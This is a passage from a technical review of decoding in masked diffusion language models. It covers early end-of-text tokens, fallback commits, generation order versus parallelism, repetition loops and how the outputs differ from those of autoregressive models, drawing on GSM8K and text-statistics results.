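With rainbow padding, which uses seven padding tokens, the model no longer needed blocks to avoid stopping early. A single padding token, separate from the end token, wasn't enough, and accuracy on GSM8K was only 15.9 per cent. The model therefore tends to commit early to any token it can predict confidently at every far position, whether or not that token also marks the end.

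A masked diffusion model can end its answer too early if it commits end-of-text tokens before filling in the earlier positions. In *Fast at the Frontier, Wrong at the Fallback*, Makarov, Xu and Kang (2026) reran a published test in which LLaDA commits one token per step. On 440 GSM8K problems, LLaDA scored 77.7 per cent with blocks of 32 tokens and 13.2 per cent with a single block of 256. Allowing end-of-text only at the leftmost mask raised the single-block score to 64.5 per cent, and full left-to-right decoding raised it to 79.3 per cent. The remaining difference of about 15 points therefore came from the order of other tokens.

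An early end-of-text token does the most damage when it lands just past the text generated so far. If the leftmost mask is at position 40 and the program commits end-of-text at 43, the rest of the answer has to fit into three tokens. Makarov and colleagues studied a three-billion-parameter version of Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion, a model trained with blocks of 32. In 139 of its GSM8K answers, the program had committed end-of-text one to four positions beyond the leftmost mask at a low-confidence step. Only 1 per cent of these answers were correct, but the model solved 84 per cent of the same problems when the program allowed end-of-text only at the leftmost mask.

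An autoregressive model can also stop too soon, but its end-of-text token always comes directly after the text written so far, so it can't set the end in advance and leave too little room for the answer. Its training also normally excludes padding from the loss, so it doesn't learn to predict long runs of padding.

### Wrong tokens at low-confidence steps

When no prediction passes the threshold, the usual fallback commits the single most probable token, wherever it is. Makarov and colleagues logged every commit at a threshold of 0.9 in four models: two sizes of Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion, LLaDA, and Fast-dLLM v2, which is a block diffusion model converted from Qwen2.5. They also solved each problem from left to right with the same network. For problems that only left-to-right decoding solved, they noted the first commit at which the two runs differed:

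| Model | Fallback's share of all commits | Share of these failures starting at a fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3B | 14% | 61% |
| Nemotron 8B | 35% | 72% |
| Fast-dLLM v2 | 11% | 70% |
| LLaDA | 17% | 68% |

The last column excludes problems that the model also failed when generating from left to right. Fallback steps also started most of the opposite cases, in which only threshold decoding succeeded. With these subtracted, fallbacks accounted for 56 to 69 per cent of the accuracy gap in three of the four models.

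A fallback could also mark a hard place in the problem without causing the failure. To test this, Makarov and colleagues replayed failed runs of Nemotron 3B and Fast-dLLM v2, changing only the first step that differed so that the program committed tokens at the leftmost mask. This repaired 7 to 39 percentage points more of the failed answers than changing a similar earlier step did. The replays cover all kinds of first difference, not only fallbacks, but they support the view that these commits contribute to the failures.

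To separate order from parallelism, Makarov and colleagues compared four rules on GSM8K. Two committed the most confident tokens anywhere in the window, and two worked from the leftmost mask. In each pair, one rule committed a single token per step. The other could commit several, but only if each passed the threshold. In the left-to-right version, these tokens also had to form an unbroken run from the leftmost mask. If that mask did not pass, the program filled it alone. The accuracies in per cent were:

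| Model and window | Anywhere, one | Anywhere, several | Leftmost, one | Leftmost, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3B, 256 | 55.0 | 54.5 | 88.0 | 88.1 |
| Nemotron 8B, 256 | 73.3 | 73.8 | 88.9 | 88.8 |
| LLaDA, prompt A, 256 | 49.9 | 50.6 | 71.9 | 71.6 |
| LLaDA, prompt B, 256 | 36.2 | 35.5 | 82.2 | 82.3 |
| Fast-dLLM v2, 128 | 82.0 | 79.4 | 86.6 | 85.4 |

Order made a difference of 5 to 46 points on average, while parallelism made a difference of at most about two. Much of the order effect came from early end-of-text tokens. When the program allowed them only at the leftmost mask, the effect vanished in Nemotron and shrank to 18 and 25 points in LLaDA. It stayed at five points in Fast-dLLM v2, where ordinary tokens caused the loss.

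Committing tokens in parallel can reduce accuracy much more under rules other than the confidence threshold. In the test by Horvitz and colleagues, LLaDA lost more than half of its accuracy on GSM8K when it had to commit two tokens at every step. By contrast, the threshold allows several tokens in a step only when the network is confident about each. Even with the threshold, Makarov and colleagues found that accuracy on MATH-500 fell by four to six points in two models.

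Their results apply mainly to windows wider than the blocks used in training. In blocks of 32 tokens, Nemotron's mathematics scores changed by at most 1.6 points when it filled in tokens only from the leftmost mask. They did not test Sudoku or planning, where an order other than left to right may be better.

Autoregressive models also have to commit to uncertain tokens and normally can't revise them, but they always have the preceding text. They come closest to the masked diffusion error when a prompt requires the answer before the reasoning, because the model then also fixes a token before generating the text that should support it. In Yu and colleagues' test, Qwen lost most of its accuracy with such a prompt.

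### Repetition

Zhong and colleagues found that when LLaDA2-flash got stuck in a loop, repeating itself until it filled the 32,000-token context window, its answers had five to seven times the normal parallelism and a Kendall's tau near zero. They attribute this to entropy collapse, in which the network predicts each next phrase with near certainty, so the program commits many tokens at once.

The low tau doesn't prove that the model wrote the repeated text out of order, since tokens committed in the same step count as ties, which lower tau. If the normal rate were three tokens per step, roughly what Makarov and colleagues measured in the original LLaDA, the repetitive answers would average 15 to 21 tokens per step. In a block of 32 tokens, tau could then be at most about 0.55 at the lower rate and 0.35 at the higher one, even if the model wrote strictly from left to right.

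The repetition is also more likely to cause the high parallelism than to result from it. Once a sentence has appeared several times, the next copy is easy to predict, and all of its tokens can pass the threshold together. Autoregressive models get stuck in similar loops, especially at temperature zero, although they write each copy one token at a time. Left-to-right decoding of LLaDA2-flash would therefore slow the loop but might not prevent it. Rerunning the same prompts at one token per step could settle whether parallelism causes the repetition.

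Some repetition comes from the diffusion procedure. The runs of commas described in *Why Mask Diffusion Does Not Work* occur only when the model generates several tokens in parallel at positions far from existing text, so left-to-right decoding at one token per step avoids them. Lowering the probability of the end-of-text token can also cause repetition. Kim and colleagues found that the model then often wrote past the natural end of its answer and solved the same problem again.

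### How finished texts differ

*Differences in Text Generated by Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found degenerate answers much more often among diffusion models. Ten models of each type continued 1,000 web texts using their default settings. Removing answers that were extremely short or excessively repetitive left 99 per cent of the autoregressive texts but only 75 per cent of the diffusion texts, including just 215 of Dream's 1,000.

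Zhang and colleagues then measured three properties of the remaining texts. N-gram entropy describes how widely a collection spreads over different short sequences of tokens. The other two use an embedding, a vector of length one that represents the meaning of a passage:

coherence = average of emb(sentence i) · emb(sentence i + 1)

diversity = 1 − average of emb(text x) · emb(text y)

The dot product is higher when two passages have similar meanings. These are the averages for each type, with the range across its ten models in brackets:

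| Measure | Autoregressive | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of three-token sequences | 12.50 (12.03–12.73) | 11.46 (9.91–11.96) |
| Coherence | 0.604 (0.557–0.634) | 0.649 (0.625–0.665) |
| Diversity | 0.589 (0.569–0.604) | 0.597 (0.580–0.620) |

The entropy ranges of the two model types don't overlap. Unequal amounts of text may explain part of the gap, since a smaller collection tends to have a lower measured entropy, but probably not all of it, because Fast-dLLM v2 had 982 texts left and still had lower entropy than every autoregressive model. The difference in diversity between the two types is tiny compared with the variation within each type. Higher coherence isn't always better, since a text that repeats one sentence would get a perfect coherence score.

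To find the causes, Zhang and colleagues trained models with 120 million parameters on eight objectives, changing one part of the autoregressive objective at a time until it became the diffusion objective. All the models generated text from left to right at temperature one, and the researchers compared checkpoints with equal next-token loss. Text from models that used context on both sides had clearly higher coherence and diversity than text from models that used only the context on the left. Masking the input, restricting the loss to masked tokens and weighting the loss had much smaller effects. Entropy was about the same for all the models. Matching the loss may have required different amounts of training, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of the objective.

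The lower entropy came from the decoding rule. Zhang and colleagues compared left-to-right decoding with several other rules on the same trained diffusion model. Random order and lowest-entropy selection barely changed n-gram entropy, but low-confidence remasking and a threshold version of it reduced n-gram entropy.

N-gram entropy is only a proxy for the entropy of whole texts, which is hard to compute for these rules. Zhang and colleagues therefore scored the texts from each confidence rule with the probabilities that the same network gives them from left to right. The average negative log-probability is a cross-entropy, which can't be lower than the true entropy of those texts:

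H(confidence) ≤ H(confidence, left-to-right) < H(left-to-right)

The first inequality always holds, and the measurements established the second. The confidence rules therefore reduced the entropy of the full distribution, not just of short sequences.

This reduction in entropy comes from the filter that Jeon and colleagues blame for the loss of variety across repeated answers. Generation order and parallelism are not the cause, because drawing new tokens at the chosen positions brought entropy back to about the left-to-right level. The filter consistently raised coherence, but it increased diversity on web text and reduced it on children's stories.

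The diffusion models' higher diversity is consistent with their loss of variety in repeated sampling. Zhang and colleagues compared texts written from different prompts, whereas Pass@k depends on how much the answers to a single prompt vary. A model could write very different texts for different prompts and still give nearly the same answer whenever a prompt is repeated.

Comparisons that don't match the decoding settings can attribute such effects to the wrong cause. *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares 1,000 short stories from each type of model. It reports similar variety in words and word pairs but much greater structural variety from the diffusion model, while the autoregressive model often began with "Once upon a time". The paper attributes this to committing to tokens from left to right, since a stock opening then constrains everything after it. However,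 the autoregressive model sampled only from the most likely tokens, at a temperature of 0.8, while the diffusion model started at 1.2 and had a penalty for repeating tokens. These settings alone could make the autoregressive openings more uniform. A model that had learned the training distribution exactly, sampled at a temperature of 1, would use the stock opening as often as the training stories do, in any generation order.
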